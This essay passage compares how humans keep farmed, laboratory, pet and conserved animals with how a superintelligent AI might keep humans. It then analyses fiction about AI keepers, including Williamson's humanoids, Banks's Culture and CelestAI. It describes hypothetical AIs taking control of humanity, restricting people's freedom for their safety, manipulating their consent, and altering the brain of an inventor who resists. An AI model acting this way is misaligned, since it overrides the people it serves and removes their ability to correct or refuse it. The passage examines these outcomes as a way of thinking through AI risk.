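The harm is clearest in animals bred to suit owners' tastes. Breeders gave pugs and French bulldogs the flat faces and large eyes that many people find endearing, but that skull shape can obstruct their breathing. In a study of British veterinary records, Dan O'Neill and colleagues found that pugs were about 1.9 times as likely as other dogs to have at least one disorder in a year, and about 54 times as likely to have the breathing disorder associated with flat faces.

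Owners often don't recognize their pets' health problems. Rowena Packer and colleagues found that 58% of owners whose dogs had clear signs of obstructed breathing said their dog had no breathing problem, apparently because they considered snorting normal for the breed. In a later survey of people with flat-faced dogs, 93% said they would choose the same breed again. These owners presumably love their dogs, and that love helps sustain demand for puppies with the same defect.

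Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI custodian that cares about humans but alters them to suit its tastes. It might also provide excellent medical care for the problems those alterations caused.

### Conserved animals

Conservationists want a species or a landscape to survive. Unlike most farmed, laboratory and companion animals, a wild elephant in a reserve lives with its own family, finds its own food, chooses its own mates and can walk for days before it reaches a fence. But nobody guarantees it food, and rangers usually leave a starving animal alone unless the species is rare or people caused the problem.

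Protecting a species also does not always mean protecting each animal. Managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park killed more than 14,000 elephants between 1967 and 1994 because they thought the herds were damaging the park. The brushtail possum is a protected native animal in Australia, but New Zealand, where settlers introduced it for fur, intends to eradicate it by 2050. Possums want the same things in both countries, but people treat them differently because possums are part of the landscape they are trying to preserve in Australia and not in New Zealand.

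Three American organisations, including The Nature Conservancy, estimated in 2020 that the world spent $124 billion to $143 billion a year on conserving nature, or about 0.15% of global economic output. They also estimated that governments spent two to four times as much on farming, forestry and fishing subsidies that damage nature.

### What each keeper supplies

Meaningful activity has to be understood loosely for animals, as foraging, hunting, exploring or building a nest.

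| | Farmed | Laboratory | Pet | Conserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper's motive | Meat, eggs, milk | Evidence | Company | Survival of a species or landscape |
| Subsistence | Secure until slaughter | Secure unless an experiment interferes | Usually generous | Up to the animal |
| Community | Crowds, with families split up | Companions the laboratory picks | Mainly people | Its own kind |
| Freedom of movement | Very little | Very little | House, garden and walks | Wide, within the reserve |
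| Meaningful activity | Very little | Little | Play, but seldom hunting | Nearly everything it would do in the wild |
| Reproduction | Farmer decides | Laboratory decides | Usually prevented, or directed by breeders | Mostly free |
| Privacy | Almost none | Almost none | Some hiding places | Considerable, apart from collars and cameras |

The keeper's purpose explains most of the differences in the table. Farmers need animals to grow or lay, so they provide what that requires. Pet owners want a companion, so they provide comfort but take away whatever makes an animal hard to live with. Conservationists want animals to stay wild, so they leave them most of their freedom but also leave them exposed to hunger and disease. The columns describe typical cases, and a hen in a good free-range flock may live better than a neglected parrot.

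Pet owners probably care more about individual animals than anyone else in the table, yet conserved animals have more of the five goods. If the same were true of AI custodians, one that valued people for being wild would leave them freer than one that was fond of them. But that custodian might also let them starve or decide, as the managers at Kruger did, that there were too many of them.

The retired chimpanzees don't fit this pattern, because people kept paying for their care after they stopped being useful. But laboratories kill most mice when a study finishes, and Congress has never set up a sanctuary system for them. Chimpanzees, by contrast, are few, long-lived and much like humans, and people spent years campaigning for them.

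### The price of opening a cage

Eggs are a better test of whether people's concern for animals goes beyond the purpose of keeping them, because a buyer who pays extra for a cage-free egg gets much the same egg, while the hen gains a good deal more. Poultry Times describes American cage-free housing as giving hens room to roam indoors, with perches, nests and places to scratch. It doesn't have to include outdoor access. EU rules for indoor cage-free barns allow nine hens per square metre, which gives each hen about 1,100 square centimetres, nearly 50% more than in a cage.

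Estimates of the extra cost of producing cage-free eggs vary. An older comparison in The Poultry Site's *Effects of Housing System on the Costs of Commercial Egg Production* put total costs in a cage-free aviary about 36% above those in conventional cages, with much of the difference coming from the building. Barter (2025), writing for The Humane League, an American campaign group, puts the difference at 25%, or 19 cents a dozen. She adds that shops often charge an extra $1 to $2.50.

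About half of American laying hens are now cage-free because of demand from buyers and state laws. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated the cage-free flock at 148.8 million in its report of 1 July, and Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts the share at about 48% of all laying hens in May. Ten states have laws requiring cage-free housing or sales. Hershey and Campbell's are among the companies that have kept their cage-free promises, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed theirs, according to The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026). The restaurant chain Chick-fil-A promised in 2016 to buy only cage-free eggs by 2026, but now says it may miss the deadline, partly because of bird flu (Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*).

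People object to cages much more strongly than their shopping habits suggest. The Humane League reports that 85% of American adults find it unacceptable to confine hens in cages. But a study reported in WATTAgNet's *Cage free shift study proves many consumers are indifferent* found that 55% of shoppers choose eggs mainly by price and don't distinguish between caged and cage-free. The Humane League is a campaign group and WATTAgNet is a trade publication, so each has reasons to prefer its own figure, but both figures could easily be right.

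These figures allow a rough check on Christiano's guess that people would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weak creatures want. A hen lays about 25 dozen eggs a year, so at 19 cents a dozen, keeping her out of a cage costs about $4.70 a year. For 148.8 million hens that comes to $700 million, or about 23 millionths of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion. This one improvement for one species in one country passes Christiano's threshold. Conservation spending is about 1,500 times the threshold, although much of that money protects forests, water supplies and tourism, which isn't the same as giving animals what they want.

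About 160 million American hens still live in cages, and getting them out would cost about $760 million a year, or about $2.20 per American. Even if the true cost were twice as high, each person would pay less than $5. Christiano acknowledged that people kill cows when this helps them achieve something else, but thought they wouldn't do it for arbitrarily insignificant reasons. Saving $2.20 a year is close to an arbitrarily insignificant reason for keeping hens in cages. People can therefore be as kind as Christiano says and still leave most of the animals they keep in conditions that many people call unacceptable.

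He could fairly answer that people divide their concern among tens of billions of animals, whereas an AI would have far more resources for each human it kept. If it spent a fixed share of those resources on humans, it would not need to economise on their living conditions. But it might still do so if it judged each improvement separately, as a shopper decides whether better conditions for hens are worth a higher price for eggs.

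### Horses after the car

Yudkowsky and Soares use horses to argue that humans wouldn't survive merely because they had once been useful. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars and tractors took over its work. The same fall in today's human population would leave about 1.6 billion people. They think the horses that remained were lucky, because some were still useful and others had owners who loved them. If people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride, even fewer real ones would be left.

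Horse numbers rose again in the United States, from about three million horses and mules in 1960 to about 6.6 million horses in 2023, according to an estimate by the American Horse Council, an industry body. People now keep most of them for leisure, shows or racing. A weak motive spread across many keepers was enough to sustain millions of animals that the economy no longer needed. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody has built an artificial horse yet, whereas an AI could quickly design something it liked better than people.

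The change of motive also affected how horses live. The owner of a cart horse in 1900 needed it strong enough to pull, and often sold it for slaughter when it no longer could. A girl who keeps a pony today may pay for its operations and look after it into old age. But the pony may spend most of the day alone in a stable, when it would choose to live in a herd. Racehorses still have to perform, and Mellor and colleagues write that a tired horse under the whip may feel helpless as well as hurt, because it can't get away from the jockey.

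Something similar might happen to people if an AI stopped needing them to run its power stations but still liked having them around. They might get better food and medical care but have far less to do.

### Creatures that can say what they want

The most obvious difference between humans and hens is that humans could explain their wishes to a custodian. An owner who mistakes a pug's labored breathing for ordinary snoring might not do so if the pug could talk. Christiano's helper, which asks before acting and stops when people object, depends on this ability to communicate.

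Being able to speak helps when a keeper is willing to act on what the kept want but doesn't already know what that is. Many keepers do know what their animals want. In experiments, hens about to lay have squeezed through narrow gaps and pushed open heavy doors to reach a nest, so farmers who used bare cages must have had enough evidence that hens want one. Speech hasn't always protected people from other people, either. American slaveholders could ask the men and women they held what they wanted, and they knew that many wanted to leave.

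### Competition, and keepers who argue

Farmers would probably treat animals better if they didn't have to compete. Inge Vleemingh, a Dutch farmer whose sows live outside cages, told The Brussels Times that she still has to compete with cheaper products from caged animals. If only one farmer adopts a better system, she may lose customers to farmers who haven't.

Laws can solve this within a country's borders but may also move the cages abroad. According to Animal Policy International's *EU Egg Imports* (2026), the value of EU egg imports rose from about €40 million in 2021 to €336 million in 2025, and about nine in ten of the imported eggs and egg products come from caged hens. The campaign group estimates that at least nine million caged hens supply these imports. That equals about 2% of the number of hens in the EU, so imports have offset little of the improvement so far.

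Factory farming is a poor guide to how an AI that was the sole custodian of humans would behave, because the AI would face no competitive pressure and wouldn't need people for food. The closest parallel to factory farming would be an AI that kept people to produce something it could sell, such as information for an alien buyer, and had rivals offering the same thing. Pets are a better comparison for a custodian without competitors. Flat-faced dogs, for example, are harmed because buyers like how they look, even though nobody forces families to buy them.

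An AI with no competitors would also lack one source of pressure to treat people better. Farmers have moved hens out of cages largely because other people objected and took their objections to shops, courts and parliaments. A single AI keeping humans might have no other keeper to object if it treated them badly, and the humans themselves would have no power to make it listen.

### Whether concern grows with time

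Human concern for animals has grown, so an optimist might expect an AI's concern for humans to grow too. In the American egg industry, the cage-free share rose from about 42% in February 2025 to 48% in May 2026. In Europe, about 1.4 million people signed a petition to end caged farming, and in 2021 the European Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, and The Brussels Times' *EU’s new Livestock Strategy prioritizes competitiveness amid animal welfare concerns* reported that the proposal was still pending in July 2026.

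A draft leaked that November would give existing egg farms 12 years, possibly until 2040, to stop using cages, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*. About 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, were still in cages in 2025. The Commission provisionally estimates that the reform would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg, with a third of the increase due to ending the killing of male chicks. For someone who eats 200 eggs a year, that is about 60 cents. Commercial hens usually lay for little more than a year before slaughter, so roughly ten generations could live in cages during the transition.

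The number of land animals that people slaughter rose continuously over the 60 years in which much of the concern for animals developed. People became kinder to some animals while their demand for meat put far more animals on farms. An AI that kept humans could likewise come to care more about them without improving most people's lives, if its other plans for them grew faster.

An AI may lack whatever makes people care about animals. Humans evolved feelings that help them look after infants and live in groups, and they readily extend these feelings to creatures with large eyes or expressive faces. They build sanctuaries for chimpanzees and pay for surgery on dogs, but rarely worry about fish. An AI without such feelings might be fairer, because it wouldn't favor appealing creatures, or it might not care about any of them.

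Training on human writing could give an AI something similar to these feelings, as Christiano hopes. But that writing includes chicken recipes as well as stories about beloved dogs. An AI could learn from it that weaker creatures deserve kindness, and also that a more intelligent species is entitled to decide where they live, whether they breed and what they are used for.

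## Fiction about human life under superintelligent keepers

Many stories also depict people being kept the way people keep animals. These stories are useful as thought experiments because a novelist can give a keeper any motive, work out what daily life under that keeper would be like, and let readers decide whether they would want to live that way.

### Robots that take away the knives

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), small black robots arrive in an American town and offer everyone a free trial. These humanoids are all parts of one brain on a distant planet, and their only aim is their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". When a salesman named Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid politely tells him that it doesn't punish anyone and asks him to drive safely until every car has a humanoid driver.

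The humanoids give Underhill's family a splendid house, excellent meals and expert medical care, but forbid anything that could hurt someone. In the text that Silverberg reprinted in *Men and Machines*, Underhill's wife Aurora can't cook because stoves are hot, or sew because needles are sharp. The humanoids take away her novels because they are about unhappy people in danger, and her sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life. Her son loses his football and skates. He runs away, but is returned to school as soon as a humanoid recognises him on the road. Only humanoids can open the windows. The family members still have one another, but they have lost their freedom of movement, their privacy and nearly everything they liked to do.

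Sledge, the old man who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy their central brain. The humanoids stop him and operate on his brain, and afterwards he no longer believes that he built them or that he dislikes them. At the end of the story, Underhill tells a humanoid that he is perfectly happy because he is afraid it will operate on him too, so a custodian that measured contentment by asking people would wrongly count him as content.

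Williamson clearly wants readers to be horrified, and a Kirkus Reviews reviewer of *The Humanoids* called the story's conclusion chilling. Yet most people would approve of the Prime Directive if they read it on a label. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, it makes the same basic points as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. The trouble comes from how the humanoids rank their duties. One of them tells Sledge that respect for his freedom is subordinate to the Prime Directive, so the smallest reduction in risk outweighs any amount of freedom. Aurora might have kept her sweets if the humanoids had given her pleasure in them any weight against a few days of life.

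### The Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined far more powerful machines that leave people alone. His Culture novels describe a society of about 30 trillion people, most of whom live on enormous artificial rings that orbit stars. AIs called Minds run these habitats and the larger starships. The first AIs chose to cooperate with the people who built them rather than seize power, but people now depend on the Minds completely. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks says that humans aboard a starship have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

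The Minds are designed to want to live, to understand the universe and to enjoy doing so. They give people all five goods of a flourishing life. Most people live in large households of relatives and friends, and up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space at any time. By convention each person gives birth to one child, though nothing is compulsory. This is possible because nearly everyone can change sex. People can also secrete drugs from their own glands at will. Banks suggests that if everyone chose to spend most of their time drugged, the Culture would take this as a sign that something was wrong with ordinary life and try to improve it. In his novel *Excession*, other Minds shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission.

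The Culture also deals with dangerous people individually. A drone follows a murderer for the rest of his life and stops him from killing again, while everyone else is unguarded. People who dislike the Culture can leave, although they lose its technology and its agents may watch what they do elsewhere. Before one war, the ships and habitats that opposed fighting declared themselves neutral, and many never fully rejoined.

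People in Banks's Culture lack importance. Anyone can propose a vote on anything, but machines usually carry out the result, and even the most arrogant ships only "pretend to listen" when their passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Banks thinks people hate to feel useless almost as much as they hate to feel exploited, so he has a small section of the Culture do good works among other civilisations, which lets the rest feel useful at second hand.

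Banks presents the Culture as a place readers would want to live, though he admits they might find it either very peaceful or rather disappointing. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, also describes the Culture as a liberal utopia, but one with "dark places and puzzles."

### What separates the Culture from the humanoids

By Sparrow's standard, Aurora and the people of the Culture are equally unfree, because both live under machines that nobody can overrule. If one horrifies readers and the other attracts them, something besides the keeper's power must explain the difference. The obvious candidate is that the Minds let people refuse their help.

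The two settings differ in many other ways, so a cleaner test is to change one thing in Williamson's story. Suppose the humanoids warned people about dangers but gave back the needles, novels and skates to anyone who asked. Aurora could cook again and her son could play football. Most of the horror would be gone, even though the humanoids would be as powerful as before.

This change would do nothing for Underhill's daughter Gay, who has always dreamed of being a great musician. The humanoids let her play the violin and give her excellent lessons, but she stops because she can never be as good as they are. In Banks's novel *Look to Windward*, a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music just like his. The Mind says that it could, and compares him to people who spend days climbing a mountain and find others at the top who flew there for a picnic. That is a good answer for someone who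 likes climbing, but it is less help to Gay because she wanted to be great. A keeper that lets people refuse its help can give back the activities they enjoy for their own sake, but it can't make them the best at anything.

### A keeper that can undo any injury

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel that Roger Williams put online in 2002, begins with nearly the same rules as Williamson's story. A computer called Prime Intellect obeys Asimov's Three Laws and discovers how to rewrite physical reality. It makes everyone immortal and grants almost any wish.

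Prime Intellect has the humanoids' motive but much greater powers, so it takes away different freedoms. The humanoids can't bring back a boy who has fallen out of a window, so they lock the window. Prime Intellect can restore anyone, so it doesn't need to forbid danger. Some people have themselves killed in horrible ways for sport, under contracts that stop it from helping them until they have died. It forbids only permanent death. How much a protective keeper restricts people may therefore depend on what it can repair. A custodian with good enough medicine could let people climb mountains, because treating their injuries, like feeding them, would take little of its resources.

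The heroine, Caroline, was old and dying when Prime Intellect took over. She comes to hate a world in which nothing she does has lasting consequences, and her confrontation with the machine causes it to fail. She and its inventor are left in a wilderness with no tools, where they grow old. Williams wants readers to feel some relief at this. The novel makes a fair case that a life can contain every pleasure and still lack meaningful activity. But Caroline's solution brings back infant mortality and toothache for her descendants, who had no say in it. She could also have asked Prime Intellect for a village where it interfered only to prevent death, and many readers would probably have preferred that.

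### Ponies, and companions on Mars

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a 2012 story by an author using the name Iceman, is about CelestAI, an AI built to run an online game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Its developer instructs it to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", so it uploads people into the game as ponies and gives each of them a long, interesting life. It sets them challenges at the right level of difficulty and creates friends who suit them perfectly. Although these friends exist because somebody needed them, they have minds of their own and matter as much as anyone else.

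People in the game have company, adventures and worthwhile things to do, but they can't live outside the setting that the developer happened to choose. CelestAI must get people's consent before uploading them, but it is extremely persuasive, and life on Earth becomes lonelier as more people leave. Iceman wrote the story as horror, yet many readers have wanted to go. They may be right that life as a happy pony would be better than their present one. It still matters that nobody designing a future for humanity would have chosen ponies.

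Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009) also has an AI that makes ideal companions. Its programmer told it to make people happy and added a long list of precautions. The AI decides that men and women would be happier with partners designed for them, so it moves the men to Mars and the women to Venus. A man named Stephen wakes up young and healthy beside a woman he can't help liking, and learns that he has lost his wife. The AI has given him health, comfort, beauty and affection, and the precautions left out only his attachment to the people he already loved. The AI knows that he and most other people hate what it has done, but expects them to be happy soon anyway.

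Stephen's new companion is much like the friends that CelestAI creates. The main difference is that CelestAI asks for consent first, which probably explains why fewer readers want Stephen's life than a pony's. But it is hard to say how much that consent means when CelestAI can predict exactly what will make each person say yes.

Yudkowsky commented under the story that he would probably swap the present world for Stephen's if he could, because people are dying now and in Stephen's world everyone would have more time to build something better. An outcome can be a failure compared with what was possible and still be better than the present.

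| Keeper | Dangerous activity | Choice of company | Leaving the keeper's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's humanoids | Forbidden | Allowed | Impossible |
| Banks's Minds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Prime Intellect | Allowed, but nobody stays dead | Allowed | Impossible |
| CelestAI | Allowed inside the game | Mainly friends it creates | Impossible after uploading |
| The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" | Not shown | Families separated | Impossible |

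All five keepers feed and house people well, but only the Culture lets them leave. It is also the only setting in the table that its author presents as attractive.

### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer puts humans in the place of the superintelligence and ants in the place of humans. He points out that nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never have thought of, so he writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants, because readers can see what the ants are missing. These humans sincerely try to do what the ants want, in the ants' own terms, so they are not misaligned. Conitzer simply assumes that somebody has found a way to make them do this.

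In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their ant colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In another, the humans can do as they like but get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies to spear them. The ants can't object because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

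Three of the memoirs describe humans who understand disease but can't make full use of what they know. One group continues to do only its old tasks. Another is allowed only to pass on information, but can't explain a fungus to an ant. The third is allowed to take only actions that ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony, so it can't use an antifungal. Many colonies collapse in all three cases.

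The last two groups of humans do much more. One is allowed to do anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. It fills Mars with laboratories and spreads through the galaxy to protect the ants, which will never leave Earth or learn what a planet is. The other group sets up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides to send a few ants off at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood physics would no longer be much like an ant.

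The memoirs challenge Christiano's view that a kind helper can simply ask people what they want. They suggest that a keeper may have to choose between staying within what people understand and saving them from dangers they don't understand. The humans who respect the ants' understanding let them die of a fungus, while the Council sends ants into space for reasons no ant could check.

However, this problem mainly concerns things a keeper might add to human life. People already understand company, privacy, travel, work and children, and could tell a custodian whether they had them. Aurora, for example, complained that the humanoids wouldn't even let her eat sweets. Conitzer also considers whether humans could understand nearly anything an AI proposed, given enough time and help. He is sceptical, noting that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery.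 Even so, a patient can choose sensibly whether to have an operation without understanding all the biochemistry.

### What a story can show

A story can show that a person can have one good without another. Anyone who thought that safety, comfort and a loving family were enough for a good life has to explain what is wrong with Aurora's. A story can also show that a rule, such as the Prime Directive, has a meaning its author didn't foresee. One example is enough for either purpose, even an invented one, provided it makes sense.

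Stories can't tell us how likely such a life is. In a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", Yudkowsky complained that people begin discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if those films were reports of real events. A novelist has to settle details that a forecaster can leave uncertain, and readers tend to find a detailed account more believable even though each added detail makes it less likely to be entirely right. If a story depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

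Writers also choose those details for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In McCaffery (1991), *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, Williamson says he always begins with a theme and builds a story around it. His theme for "With Folded Hands" was that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive, which determined the ending from the start. He adds that a writer may choose the least probable event because it is unexpected. Looking back, he thought the story's emotional force came from his early childhood on an isolated ranch, where he was frustrated by overprotective relatives he couldn't hate because he loved them. The humanoids may therefore resemble anxious parents more than they resemble real machines. According to Kirkus Reviews, Williamson's later novel about the same robots is more hopeful, so he didn't think the premise required a bleak ending.

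Plots need conflict, so fiction about keepers tends to leave out AIs that kill everyone quickly, which leave nobody to write about, and AIs that let people live well, which leave little to tell. Banks, for example, sets most of his Culture novels at the edges of the Culture, among spies, wars and misfits. Keepers who feed people but make them miserable are therefore probably much more common in fiction than among possible AIs. Yudkowsky said that "Failed Utopia #4-2" wasn't meant to show a probable outcome, because most programmers who made mistakes like that would just kill everyone.

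Readers also need to understand what a keeper is doing, so writers give it recognisable motives, such as protectiveness, curiosity or a wish to please. It usually speaks good English and explains itself. An AI that kept people for a reason no human could grasp would be hard to write about, though it may be no less likely. New technology can also make a story's assumptions outdated. Iceman has since retracted *Friendship Is Optimal* as a forecast, on the grounds that language models learn human values from text and work nothing like CelestAI.

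Readers' reactions are better evidence about what people value, but authors influence them too. Williamson tells his story through a man who loses his business in the first few pages. If he had told it through a woman whose child the humanoids had just cured, readmight have minded the locked windows less. Retelling a story from another character's point of view can test whether readers would still react the same way. They would probably still find the humanoids horrifying, because the child would eventually recover and want to go outside.
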